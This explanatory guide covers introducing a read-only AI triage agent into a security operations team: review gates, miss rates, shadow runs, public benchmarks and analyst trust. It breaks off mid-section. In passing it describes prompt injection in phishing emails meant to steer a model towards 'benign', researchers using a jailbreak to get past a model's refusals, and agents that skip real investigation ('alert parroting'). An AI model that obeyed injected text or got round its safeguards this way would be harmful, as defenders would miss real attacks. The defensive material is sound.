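# Introducing a narrow AI agent into an operations team: human review, analyst trust and the escalation runbook

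## What the agent does and what people do

Many organisations have a team that works through a queue of cases, such as security alerts, emails that staff have reported as suspicious, payments that look fraudulent, and complaints about abuse on a platform. Analysts find out what happened in each case, decide whether it is harmful, and then close it or pass it on. They are accountable for these decisions. In computer security, the team is called a security operations centre (SOC), and most of its cases turn out to be harmless.

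A narrow agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out one bounded kind of task in such a queue. Typically it investigates an alert and proposes a verdict of benign, malicious or uncertain. Because the task is bounded, a team can test the agent by counting how often it gets one kind of case right. The team chooses separately how much of the agent's work people check, and most of the difficulty is in that choice.

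### One case, by hand and with an agent

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. Suppose an alert arrives because a machine on the campus network has exchanged traffic with a suspicious outside address. The analyst looks the address up with reputation services, which collect reports of malicious activity, and then searches the central logs to find which internal address was in contact with it at that time. Internal addresses pass from device to device, so the analyst needs another tool to find the machine that held the address then, and another to find the machine's owner. These systems don't share data with each other, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next.

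The analyst then judges whether the event was an intrusion or ordinary activity that happened to match a detection rule. This judgement takes a small fraction of the total time. The analyst writes a report, attaches the evidence, and closes the case or escalates it. Escalating a case means passing it from the agent to a person, or from one person to a more senior one.

The agent takes over the lookups and the first draft of the report. The analyst enters a ticket number. A language model then alternates between reasoning about which fact is still missing and calling a tool that can supply it, until it has enough for a report with an assessment, a recommendation and screenshots of the evidence. The analyst reads the draft, asks follow-up questions or orders a new run if something looks wrong, and files the closing report under their own name.

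The agent's tools are all read-only, so it can fetch a ticket or run a search but cannot block an address or disable an account. Banstola and colleagues conclude that a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the systems the SOC depends on. This is true of the agent's own actions, but an analyst who believes a wrong verdict may close the ticket on a real attack. The university's analysts treated evidence and verdict differently, keeping at least part of the draft text on 91% of 108 tickets and the verdict on only 67%.

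### An invented team, and two kinds of error

The running example is an invented team that receives 600 alerts a day in three case classes. A case class is a group of cases similar enough to share one procedure and one measured error rate. The base rate is the share of cases in a class that are harmful.

| Case class (invented) | Cases a day | Harmful cases a day (base rate) | Agent right in testing | Agent wrong, per day | Score for answering "benign" every time |
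|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported phishing emails | 300 | 30 (10%) | about 97% | 9 | 90% |
| Unusual sign-ins | 200 | 4 (2%) | about 96% | 8 | 98% |
| Server malware alerts | 100 | 20 (20%) | about 80% | 20 | 80% |
| All | 600 | 54 (9%) | about 94% | 37 | 91% |

As the last column shows, labeling every unusual sign-in "benign" would be correct more often than the agent is, but it would catch no malicious ones.

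So the share of right answers is a poor guide by itself, and the two kinds of error need to be counted separately. A missed case is a harmful case that gets a verdict of benign (statisticians call it a false negative). A false alarm is a harmless case that gets a verdict of malicious (a false positive). Recall is the share of harmful cases that the agent or analyst recognises as harmful. In the sign-in example, leaving uncertain verdicts aside, the agent is right 96% of the time and wrong 8 times a day. If all 8 errors are false alarms, it has caught all 4 harmful sign-ins and its recall is 100%. If it has missed all 4 and raised 4 false alarms, its recall is zero. The range is narrower for phishing, because even if all 9 errors are missed cases, the agent still catches 21 of the 30 harmful emails, a recall of 70%.

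*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey of security practitioners by the training institute SANS, found that 45% track the time and money AI saves them, but only 25% track recall, the share of real attacks it catches. A team that tracks only the savings could see its workload fall for months while the agent missed a large share of real attacks.

Missed cases deserve the attention because they usually do more harm than false alarms. An analyst who checks a false alarm finds that it is harmless and corrects the error. A missed case is closed, nobody has a reason to reopen it, and the attacker keeps whatever access they had. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) calls this the worst failure such an agent can have, a notable admission in the marketing of a company that sells these agents. The survey evidence on the harm is indirect.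 Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of 250 security professionals said an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident. The vendor Prophet Security ran that survey, and uninvestigated alerts are only a proxy for alerts that someone investigated and misjudged.

A little arithmetic shows how far the imbalance reaches. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Closing the case has an expected cost of *pM*. Treating it as harmful has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The two are equal when

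*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability for sending an alert to an analyst is just under 2%, which is about the base rate for the invented team's sign-in alerts. A sign-in alert is therefore worth an analyst's time even without further evidence, and closing it makes sense only if the agent's evidence lowers the probability of a real case well below 2%.

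The ratio varies, though. False alarms take up hours that analysts need for real attacks. If the agent can act on its verdict, say by taking a server offline during the working day, one false alarm may do more harm than many missed nuisance emails.

### Three ways to divide the work

A review gate is a point where a person must check the agent's work, before or after it takes effect. Teams can place these gates in roughly three ways.

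In the most cautious arrangement, the agent investigates and drafts a result, and no case closes until an analyst approves it, as at the university. The invented team would make 600 approvals a day, and an analyst would see each of the 37 wrong verdicts and could catch it. But analysts may miss some, because after a long run of correct phishing verdicts they have little reason to read the next one closely. Automation bias then sets in, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself. This arrangement also saves analysts a limited amount of work, because they still handle every case.

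Alternatively, people review only some results. Under a written rule, certain cases go to an analyst, for example every uncertain verdict and every server malware alert. The rest go to automatic closure, which means they close on the agent's verdict without a person looking at them. If the invented team closed its phishing cases this way and kept people on everything else, its analysts would read 300 cases a day instead of 600. Nobody would correct the 9 wrong phishing verdicts, so the team would need to know from testing how many of them are missed cases.

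Alternatively, the agent closes the cases and analysts check a sample afterwards. With a sample of one case in twenty, the invented team reads 30 cases a day, and any particular missed case has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. This is useful for measuring the agent's error rate but not for catching individual attacks. The checks also come late. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026), Bromiley, an incident responder who also wrote the survey, described an intrusion in which the attacker went from first reconnaissance to moving between machines within minutes, so a check the next morning would have come after the damage was done.

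A team can set a different level of human review for each type of case, although vendors often describe the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as one the whole team makes at once. The invented team could sample its phishing cases, review some of its sign-ins and approve every malware verdict in the same week. Practitioners' confidence also varies by task. When Bromiley asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 49% chose the classification of threats, 37% chose alert triage, and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, which is the task an automatic closure depends on.

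### Trusting the agent too much or too little

Calibrated trust means relying heavily on the agent where it is reliable and little where it is not. Bromiley told Help Net Security that calibration means knowing "how much doubt a given output has earned", and that an analyst should verify in proportion to how serious an error would be. He thinks analysts can learn in a classroom how a tool fails and what to check before acting, but that calibration comes from repetition, which training can provide in a setting where mistakes do little harm.

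The usual terms for relying on automation too much or too little are misuse and disuse, which come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). In the invented team, an analyst who accepts every malware verdict is misusing the agent and lets 20 errors through each day. An example of disuse is a colleague who reinvestigates all 300 phishing reports from scratch. The colleague looks diligent but repeats 291 investigations that the agent got right, using time that the malware alerts needed.

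An analyst who has heard that the agent is "about 94% accurate" and trusts it to that degree everywhere will trust its phishing verdicts slightly too little and its malware verdicts far too much, because the average doesn't match the agent's accuracy on any of the three classes. Errors are also too common to ignore. About two-thirds of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times.

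### How common such agents are in late 2026

AI of some kind is now normal in security operations. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 people working in monitoring or security operations use AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% of all respondents use them as a defined part of the SOC's work, while 43% use them outside any defined workflow. This is probably the best survey available, but it doesn't show how many teams use a tested agent, because it counts tools of every sort, including a chatbot that an analyst pastes a log into.

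In Bromiley's survey, 78% of practitioners use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Of those users, 7% call their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight, which is about one in twenty of all respondents. Both surveys have commercial ties. SANS (2026) lists fourteen companies as sponsors of the AI survey, including Google and Microsoft, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security.

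Estimates of AI agent adoption vary widely. Gartner put the market penetration of stand-alone SOC agents at 1% to 5% in June 2026, according to Dropzone AI, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants built into existing security products. A Gartner survey from the year before, which MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) quotes, found that 42% of cybersecurity leaders were piloting or using AI agents to detect and respond to threats. The difference probably reflects what was counted rather than a fall in adoption. The survey included pilots and let the leaders decide what counted as an agent, and Gartner warns that many features sold as "agents" are really assistants.

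Vendors' own surveys report high rates of AI use. Dropzone AI found that 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, which gives no sample size or method. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of the 250 respondents to Prophet Security's survey run AI in their SOC, a figure that again covers more than agents. Dropzone AI says that 55% of alerts go uninvestigated, while Prophet Security puts the share at 28%.

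The use of AI agents in SOCs is growing, but it is less clear how many SOCs use them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that use grew by 118% in a year, based on the SOC-CMM maturity survey of roughly 200 SOCs. The article comes from another vendor, Conifers, and the starting level is unstated, so the growth rate doesn't show how common agents are. The same survey found that only about 10% of SOCs were getting excellent value from AI, while 71% were getting some value or none. A fair guess is that a small minority of SOCs had a real investigating agent in routine use by late 2026 and many more were trying one out, but no independent survey has yet counted them by a strict definition.

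A team introducing an agent first picks one case class and tests the agent on it before its verdicts count. The analysts then learn where the agent is right and where it errs. The team needs to know this before it can sensibly design the human review or write the rules that send each case to the agent or to a person. Next, the team makes sure that somebody picks up every case the agent hands over. Finally, it expands or reduces the agent's authority as the evidence comes in.

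## Choosing the first cases and testing the agent before it acts

### Which case class goes first

A good first class of cases is frequent and repetitive, and it lets people check the agent's verdicts afterwards and undo most of the damage from a wrong one. Frequency matters mainly because a team can learn how often the agent misses attacks only from harmful cases, and a class that produces one harmful case a month would take years to supply enough of them. Repetition matters because good results on last week's cases predict good results on next week's only if the two sets are similar.

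The team can check the agent's verdicts afterwards only if the evidence lasts. A reported email stays in the mailbox, so an analyst can still check a week later whether its link led to a fake login page. Other verdicts depend on what a user remembers, or on logs that the organisation deletes after a few days, and the team can't measure the agent's accuracy on those cases once the evidence is gone.

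Whether a team can undo a mistake depends partly on how soon it catches it. The team can reopen a closed phishing report and delete the email from every mailbox, but it can't take back a password that somebody typed into the fake page an hour earlier. The best first class of cases is one where a day's delay usually does little harm.

In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published joint guidance on AI agents with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed's summary, the guidance advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy. A SOC can't fully follow the "non-sensitive" part, because nearly every alert involves somebody's mail or login history. It has to keep the risk low by choosing which alerts the agent handles and limiting the agent's tools.

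IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, has a longer list of factors. Some make an error more harmful, such as access to sensitive data or the power to change records. Others make an error more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to text from untrusted outsiders. The framework also describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT tickets. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

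The scoring method would work in a SOC, but the 60% probably wouldn't apply there. An attacker won't report a wrongly closed alert the way an employee will complain within minutes about a failed password reset.

Some classes of cases don't need an agent. Elastic, a software company whose security team uses the company's own products, runs an ordinary query wherever the answer comes from the same search with one or two values changed, because such queries are faster and cheaper. The team keeps its agents for work that takes reading and reasoning, such as finding patterns in old case comments. If a rule fires every night because of one known backup server, an operations team should fix the rule.

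The invented team should start with reported phishing, because it receives 30 harmful emails a day and most of the evidence is in the email itself. The sign-in class has only 4 harmful cases a day, so testing takes longer. Analysts would most welcome help with the server malware alerts, but those are a poor place to start because one verdict in five is wrong. The drawback of phishing is that attackers write the emails and can add text that steers a language model towards a verdict of benign, a technique called prompt injection.

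The agent's task within the class should also be small. Deciding whether one alert deserves attention is a safer first task than reconstructing an intrusion. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 25 training incidents, each with several questions about what the attacker had done. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered about 82% of the questions correctly but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Newer models have come out since, but they probably still get far more individual answers right than whole incidents, because later answers in an investigation depend on earlier ones.

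### Why the agent starts with read-only tools

The university's agent described earlier could look things up but couldn't change anything. Copying this arrangement limits the damage from a bad run or a successful prompt injection. It also prevents the agent from altering the cases the team is using to measure it, for example by blocking an address or closing a ticket.

The limit has to be built into the system rather than written into the agent's instructions. IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. In practice, the agent gets its own account without write permission. Before the trial, someone has the agent attempt a forbidden action and checks that the system blocks it.

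Read-only access still carries some risk. An agent may reveal to a sender that an address is live by opening a link in a reported email, or disclose a confidential document by sending an attachment to an outside scanning service. The team therefore needs a list of permitted lookups and should treat any lookup that sends data outside the organisation as an action.

### The shadow run, step by step

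In a shadow run, the agent works live cases, but analysts don't see its verdicts, which have no effect on the cases. The invented team can therefore test all three classes at once and still introduce the agent only for phishing.

For two or three weeks before introducing the agent, the team records its own minutes per case, the share of cases it escalates, and its errors. Without its own figure for time per case, the team can't tell later whether the agent saved any time. In the user study behind *SherAgent* (2026), a system for automated attack investigation, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. At that pace, the invented team's 100 daily malware alerts would take 17 to 33 hours of work.

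Analysts' errors are harder to record. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon Web Services, estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. The paper attributes these figures to operational data but doesn't explain how they were measured, so they can't replace a local figure. A team can get its own by asking a second analyst to rework a random sample of closed cases without seeing the first verdict. The agent can then be compared fairly with real analysts, who also make mistakes. If they miss 10% of malicious emails, an agent that misses 5% is an improvement.

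Next, the team freezes the agent, keeping the same model, instructions and tools for the whole run. If someone improves the prompt in the second week, the count starts again, because the first week's results came from a different agent.

The agent then runs on each case as it arrives and writes its verdict, its stated confidence and its evidence to a table that analysts can't open. If it runs an hour later, the analyst's notes may already be in the ticket, and the agent will read the answer there. The table should also record every run that crashes or ends in a refusal. GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors in tests by Jajodia and colleagues, who used a jailbreak prompt to get it through all the tasks. A SOC shouldn't rely on a jailbreak, so it needs to know how often its model refuses ordinary work.

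Meanwhile, the analysts work the queue as usual. They know that a trial is running, but they decide each case without seeing the agent's assessment, because an analyst who has just read a confident explanation of why an email is harmless can't give an independent second opinion on it.

When the agent and the analyst disagree, a second expert reviews both verdicts and their evidence, without knowing which came from the agent, and decides. For phishing, the invented team can expect roughly nine disagreements a day from the agent's errors, plus those where the analyst was wrong. Even experts will not always agree. Begimher and colleagues had one security engineer label each test case and a second review it, and the two disagreed on about 8% of cases before discussing them. The researchers had staged the events behind those cases, so real alerts probably cause more disagreement.

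The agent and the analyst can make the same mistake, and a review of only their disagreements would miss it. The second expert should also review a random sample of cases that both called benign. Such a sample will rarely contain an attack, so the team also adds planted cases, with known answers, to the queue. Past incidents are a good source of these. For their benchmark, Begimher and colleagues took 129 incident patterns from internal security response records, rebuilt similar cloud systems and replayed attacks there, so that the agent searched real logs. A language model produced variations with different names, regions and timings, and engineers rejected about 15% of them because they were unrealistic or contained too little evidence.

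The SherAgent paper examined 596 alerts and found that most attacks were over within four hours, but a few lasted more than a day and the longest up to a month. So the team should recheck its labels about a month after the run ends and correct any case that has since turned out to be part of an intrusion.

An agent can also reach the right verdict with very little investigation. Begimher and colleagues use the term "alert parroting" for an agent that restates the alert in new words and guesses. To detect it, they listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each attack should uncover beyond the alert. Their own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but found only 41.9% of those facts. That may be good enough for deciding whether to escalate, but analysts shouldn't treat such an agent's report as a complete account. The second expert can check for parroting by reading a few dozen cases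 that the agent got right.

### Why the average misleads

The team then counts missed cases and false alarms separately for each class. It counts an uncertain verdict as malicious, because both verdicts send the case to an analyst. If uncertain verdicts were left out, an agent could appear to make no errors by marking every difficult case uncertain.

The invented team's pooled accuracy of 94% hides the agent's 80% accuracy on server alerts, which are a sixth of the cases but produce 20 of the 37 daily errors. The average also changes with the mix of alerts, even if the agent stays the same. With 300 malware alerts and 100 phishing reports a day, the same agent would score about 88%.

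Real results can vary just as much between classes. The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested correctly dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts overall, but the figure ranged from 82.7% for misconfigured systems to 47.8% for malicious files, depending on the type of attack. In the malicious-file class, the agent wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless alerts but caught 96.3% of the real attacks, so an analyst could trust its "benign" verdicts far more than its "malicious" ones. Weighted by case count, the published class figures average about 69% rather than 73.4%, but that discrepancy is small compared with the gap between classes.

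For sign-ins, average accuracy can rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent that always answers "benign" scores 98% but misses every attack, while the team's agent scores 96% and may miss none. The team can tell which is better only by counting the attacks each agent misses, using a test set with enough attacks for the count to be reliable.

### How many harmful cases are enough

Suppose the agent has seen *n* harmful cases and missed none of them. Its true miss rate needn't be zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is *r*, and each case is a separate chance to miss, the probability of *n* cases without a miss is

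(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which such luck would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives approximately

*r* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Only harmful cases count towards *n*, so thousands of harmless ones add nothing.

| Case class (invented) | Harmful cases in 28 days | Upper bound on miss rate if the agent misses none | Days without a miss needed to show a rate below 1% |
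|---|---|---|---|
| Reported phishing emails | 840 | 0.4% | 10 |
| Unusual sign-ins | 112 | 2.7% | 75 |
| Server malware alerts | 560 | 0.5% | 15 |

Four weeks without a missed attack on sign-ins can therefore only show that the agent's miss rate is below about 2.7%. The class has about 1,460 harmful cases a year, so the agent could still miss as many as 39 attacks a year. A single miss during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 4.2% for the sign-ins.

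The formula assumes the cases are independent. If one phishing campaign sends the same email to 200 employees, the agent will probably get all 200 right or all 200 wrong, so the team learns how it handles only one email. Planted cases can have the same problem. The 475 attacks in SIR-Bench come from at most 129 patterns, so they carry less information than 475 unrelated attacks would.

It also assumes that someone would have noticed any miss. If analysts catch 90% of attacks, roughly one harmful case in ten is left out of the count unless the agent catches it or someone finds it later. These are likely to be hard cases, which the agent may well miss too, so a measured miss rate of zero is somewhat optimistic even when the arithmetic is right.

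### What public tests have found

The closest public test to a shadow run is ALERT-BENCH, which appeared in October 2026. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs containing a multi-stage attack through a working log-search system. They gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and either dismissed or escalated the alert.

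They tested five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest made at most three tool calls and then answered. Another used each result to choose its next search. A third ran that procedure three times and took a majority vote, and the last two reviewed their own conclusions before answering. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attacks, and the worst missed 70.2%. The simplest did best, even though the majority-vote design processed more than five times as much text per alert.

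The simplest design missed 91 attacks and raised one false alarm. About 93% of its answers were right, close to the invented team's average, so a manager who saw only that figure might have put it to work.

The agents often dismissed an alert after a search returned nothing, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a machine's name. The step-by-step design dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Empty results explain at most part of the problem, because the agent had found at least one record in about two-thirds of the attacks it missed.

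Two designs had the agent review its own verdicts, and both made it less accurate. The first corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The second corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. In most of the first design's reversals, the agent had found no new evidence and had only reinterpreted what it had.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first investigates and reaches a verdict. The second, the challenger, sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The third is the judge, which may close an alert only with a positive explanation for the activity or after a thorough search. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks, or 3.1% of them, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Since 18% of the alerts were attacks, only 12 of the escalations were false alarms. At about 11 cents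 an alert, AIDA would cost the invented team about $65 a day.

These results are impressive, but the comparison rests on one scenario with little variety. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA's 218. The agents didn't have this information, so the test still measures how well they investigate, but mostly on one kind of attack. AIDA missed all three service scans and one of the two cases in which the attacker gained extra privileges. These cases are too few to judge by, but the misses are a concern. AIDA did better on a second scenario from the same collection, catching 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts.

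The challenger and the judge probably don't explain the drop in missed attacks either. In a smaller comparison on 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full design. The extra roles mainly removed false alarms. The investigator's instructions are a more likely explanation. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and include a warning that, for scanning activity, the alert may be the only signal. The researchers calibrated the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may also have helped. They didn't test the instructions separately, so this explanation is a guess.

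SIABench, which Jajodia and colleagues published in March 2026, reports much better results. GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another. However, the smaller set contained only 5 attacks, and each of the four models tested missed one. Five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably, but the result shows that a model can judge 97% of alerts correctly and still miss 20% of the attacks.

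Most of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from whether the agent has to find the evidence itself. In SIABench the agent receives the alert together with a recording of the network traffic around it, so it has to analyse the recording but doesn't have to work out where to look. In ALERT-BENCH it starts with the alert alone and can go wrong at the first search. The models differ too, since GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1. But even GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, caught 43 of 50 attacks in SIABench's larger set, far more than any of the five designs managed in ALERT-BENCH. It also flagged 18 of the 50 harmless alerts, so part of its success came from flagging too many alerts. Running the same model both ways would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

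Half of the alerts in SIABench's larger set were attacks, a much larger share than in a normal queue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% on that set and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, the invented team's sign-ins would produce about 16 false alarms a day alongside 4 real attacks.

A team that tests its agent on evidence already gathered and organized will probably get results like those on SIABench and then be disappointed. In the shadow run, the agent should have to search the real systems itself, and the second expert should first review the cases it judged benign after its searches returned nothing.

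### Elastic's 92%, and how the company measured it

Elastic connected its agents to live alerts, where they posted long summaries that analysts could see. About 40% of the verdicts were wrong. Analysts soon stopped reading the summaries, because reading a wrong one took longer than working the case by hand. A shadow run would have revealed the error rate before analysts gave up on the summaries.

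The team then kept the same model and changed the information it received. Before reaching a verdict, the agents now get the detection engineers' guide to the rule that fired, the reasons analysts gave for closing cases from that rule over the past 30 days, and personnel data, such as whether the user joined recently or is about to leave. The share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92%. This context plausibly helps, since experienced analysts know much of it from memory.

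But "correct" here means that the agent's verdict matches the closure reason an analyst chose, and the analyst could see the verdict when choosing. Elastic has also made agreeing easier than disagreeing by adding a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes the case with one click.

The 60% figure may be a better measure of accuracy than the later one. Analysts were ignoring the summaries at the time, so they made their decisions almost independently. By the later measurement, the agents had changed, but analysts had also begun reading the summaries, so their decisions were less independent. Some of the 32-point rise may therefore come from analysts agreeing more readily, and how much can't be determined from Elastic's numbers.

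The agents also use past closures as evidence, so if they call an attack benign and an analyst accepts that verdict, the closure will suggest for the next 30 days that such alerts are harmless. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times with 48 false positives. An agent that always called that rule's alerts false positives would agree with the analysts 96% of the time and miss both real detections. Elastic, which sells the software, doesn't publish the number of cases or separate missed cases from false alarms. The agents may well be as good as the company believes. It could check with little effort by hiding the verdict from analysts on a random tenth of cases and comparing the rate of agreement there with the rate on the rest.

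### The reliability sheet and the pass marks

The shadow run ends with a one-page reliability sheet. For each class of case, it records how often the agent is right, what kinds of errors it makes and how many cases these findings are based on. The invented team's sheet after 28 days might look like this, with the split between missed cases and false alarms also invented.

| | Reported phishing emails | Unusual sign-ins | Server malware alerts |
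|---|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 8,400 | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Harmful cases among them | 840 | 112 | 560 |
| Agent right | 97% | 96% | 80% |
| Missed cases | 28 (3.3%) | 0 | 112 (20%) |
| 95% upper bound on miss rate | 4.5% | 2.7% | 23% |
| False alarms | 224 (3% of harmless cases) | 224 (4%) | 448 (20%) |
| Harmful cases among "benign" verdicts | 1 in 263 | None found | 1 in 17 |
| Typical missed case | Email with no link that asks for a reply or a payment | None found | Log search came back empty |
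| Typical false alarm | Genuine bulk mail from a new supplier | Employee travelling or using a new phone | Administrator's maintenance script |
| Pass mark: upper bound on miss rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Pass mark: false alarms among harmless cases | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Result | Pass | Not yet proven | Fail |

The team sets the pass marks before the run, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieved. It compares each mark with the upper bound on the miss rate rather than the observed rate, so that an agent can't pass on a short lucky streak. The mark for phishing and malware is 5%, at most half the miss rate that Begimher and colleagues estimate for human analysts. Sign-ins get a stricter mark because a stolen account gives an attacker access to everything its owner can reach. The limit on false alarms prevents an agent from passing by flagging every case.

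The agent passes the phishing test, but this only allows it to show its verdicts to analysts, who must approve each one. Closing cases automatically would require a stricter threshold, because 28 missed cases in 28 days would average one malicious email a day that nobody reviewed.

The agent has made no serious mistakes on sign-ins, but it hasn't passed yet because 112 harmful cases are too few to show a miss rate below 1%. The team is extending the shadow run by 47 days to reach 300 harmful cases. If the agent misses one in that time, the team will need about 474, which would take roughly four months in all. Well-made planted cases can shorten the wait.

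The agent misses one in five attacks among the malware alerts, and more testing won't change that. Judging by the sheet, the likely fix is to stop it from treating an empty search as proof that a server is clean. The team can also add context, as Elastic did. Either change alters the agent, so the count for malware alerts restarts from zero.

The sheet also lists the dates of the run and the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. Accuracy can decline as attacks and systems change, so an analyst who reads the sheet six months later should be able to see how old the results are and whether they still apply to the agent in use.

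## Teaching analysts where the agent is right and where it errs

To decide whether to accept the agent's verdict on a reported email or check it by hand, an analyst has to know what the agent's errors look like and in which direction it errs. The reliability sheet gives 97% for phishing, but that figure is the same for every email in the class, so it doesn't help the analyst choose which ones to check.

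### What calibrated trust consists of

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on the agent's output, and it can differ from trust. An analyst who distrusts the agent may still accept its verdict because forty cases are waiting. A survey of how much analysts trust the agent therefore doesn't show whether they rely on it for the kinds of cases it usually gets right.

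Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the agent's ability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this ability and leads to misuse, while distrust is trust that falls short of it and leads to disuse. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in ability. An analyst in the invented team who estimates the agent's accuracy at 92% on phishing and 90% on malware has poor resolution, because the real figures, 97% and 80%, are much further apart.

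Specificity is how much an analyst's trust depends on the part of the agent's work or the situation. An analyst whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the agent's reading of a suspicious link but doubt its reading of a payment request. If the analyst's trust also has high temporal specificity, they would trust the agent less on a morning when the log system is running two hours behind.

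A general warning to be sceptical is poor training by this standard. It lowers trust in all the agent's work, including the 291 phishing verdicts a day that are right, and doesn't improve resolution. Lee and See also describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 19%. One surprising result shouldn't carry much weight, but it doesn't support the idea that suspicious people make the best reviewers.

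The review also divides people's knowledge of a system into performance (roughly, what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). The reliability sheet covers performance. Analysts also need to know something about process so they can predict errors that the sheet doesn't list. For example, an analyst who knows that the agent tends to treat an empty log search as a clean result can expect errors on any new kind of alert whose logs arrive late.

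### Which errors people can learn

An older experiment, reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), explains why some agents are easier to learn than others. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with an AI adviser named Marvin. For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's label or pressed a button that computed the right one. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the labelling rule at random, so workers couldn't learn to label objects on their own and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

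In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong on every small circle and on nothing else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost money on several small blue circles before learning to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, about 45 objects into the game, the worker settled on overriding Marvin on small circles of any colour. A worker's belief about where Marvin errs can also be too broad. Someone who overrides Marvin on all small objects loses the earnings from the small squares that Marvin labels correctly.

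Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, and usually less when the objects had more visible features. Workers could cope with some inconsistency. When Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on the others, more of them chose well as the game went on. But when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers who chose well stayed near half.

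The payoffs may explain part of that last result. For objects outside the rule, accepting Marvin's label earned workers 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so they gained little by learning to trust it there. The general finding is still plausible, since people can learn that an agent is wrong on small circles but will struggle to learn that its errors are scattered and only more frequent on small circles.

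Bansal and colleagues told workers the result of every choice at once, which a SOC can't do. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict of benign usually hears nothing more about the case. Such errors are also rare. The invented team's agent missed 28 malicious emails among 8,400 reports, or one in 300, so an analyst who handles 50 reports a day would meet one about every six working days and wouldn't learn that the verdict was wrong after accepting it. Because analysts learn slowly from live work about the errors that matter most, the team has to teach them about those errors using cases whose answers it already has.

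### Choosing which error patterns to teach

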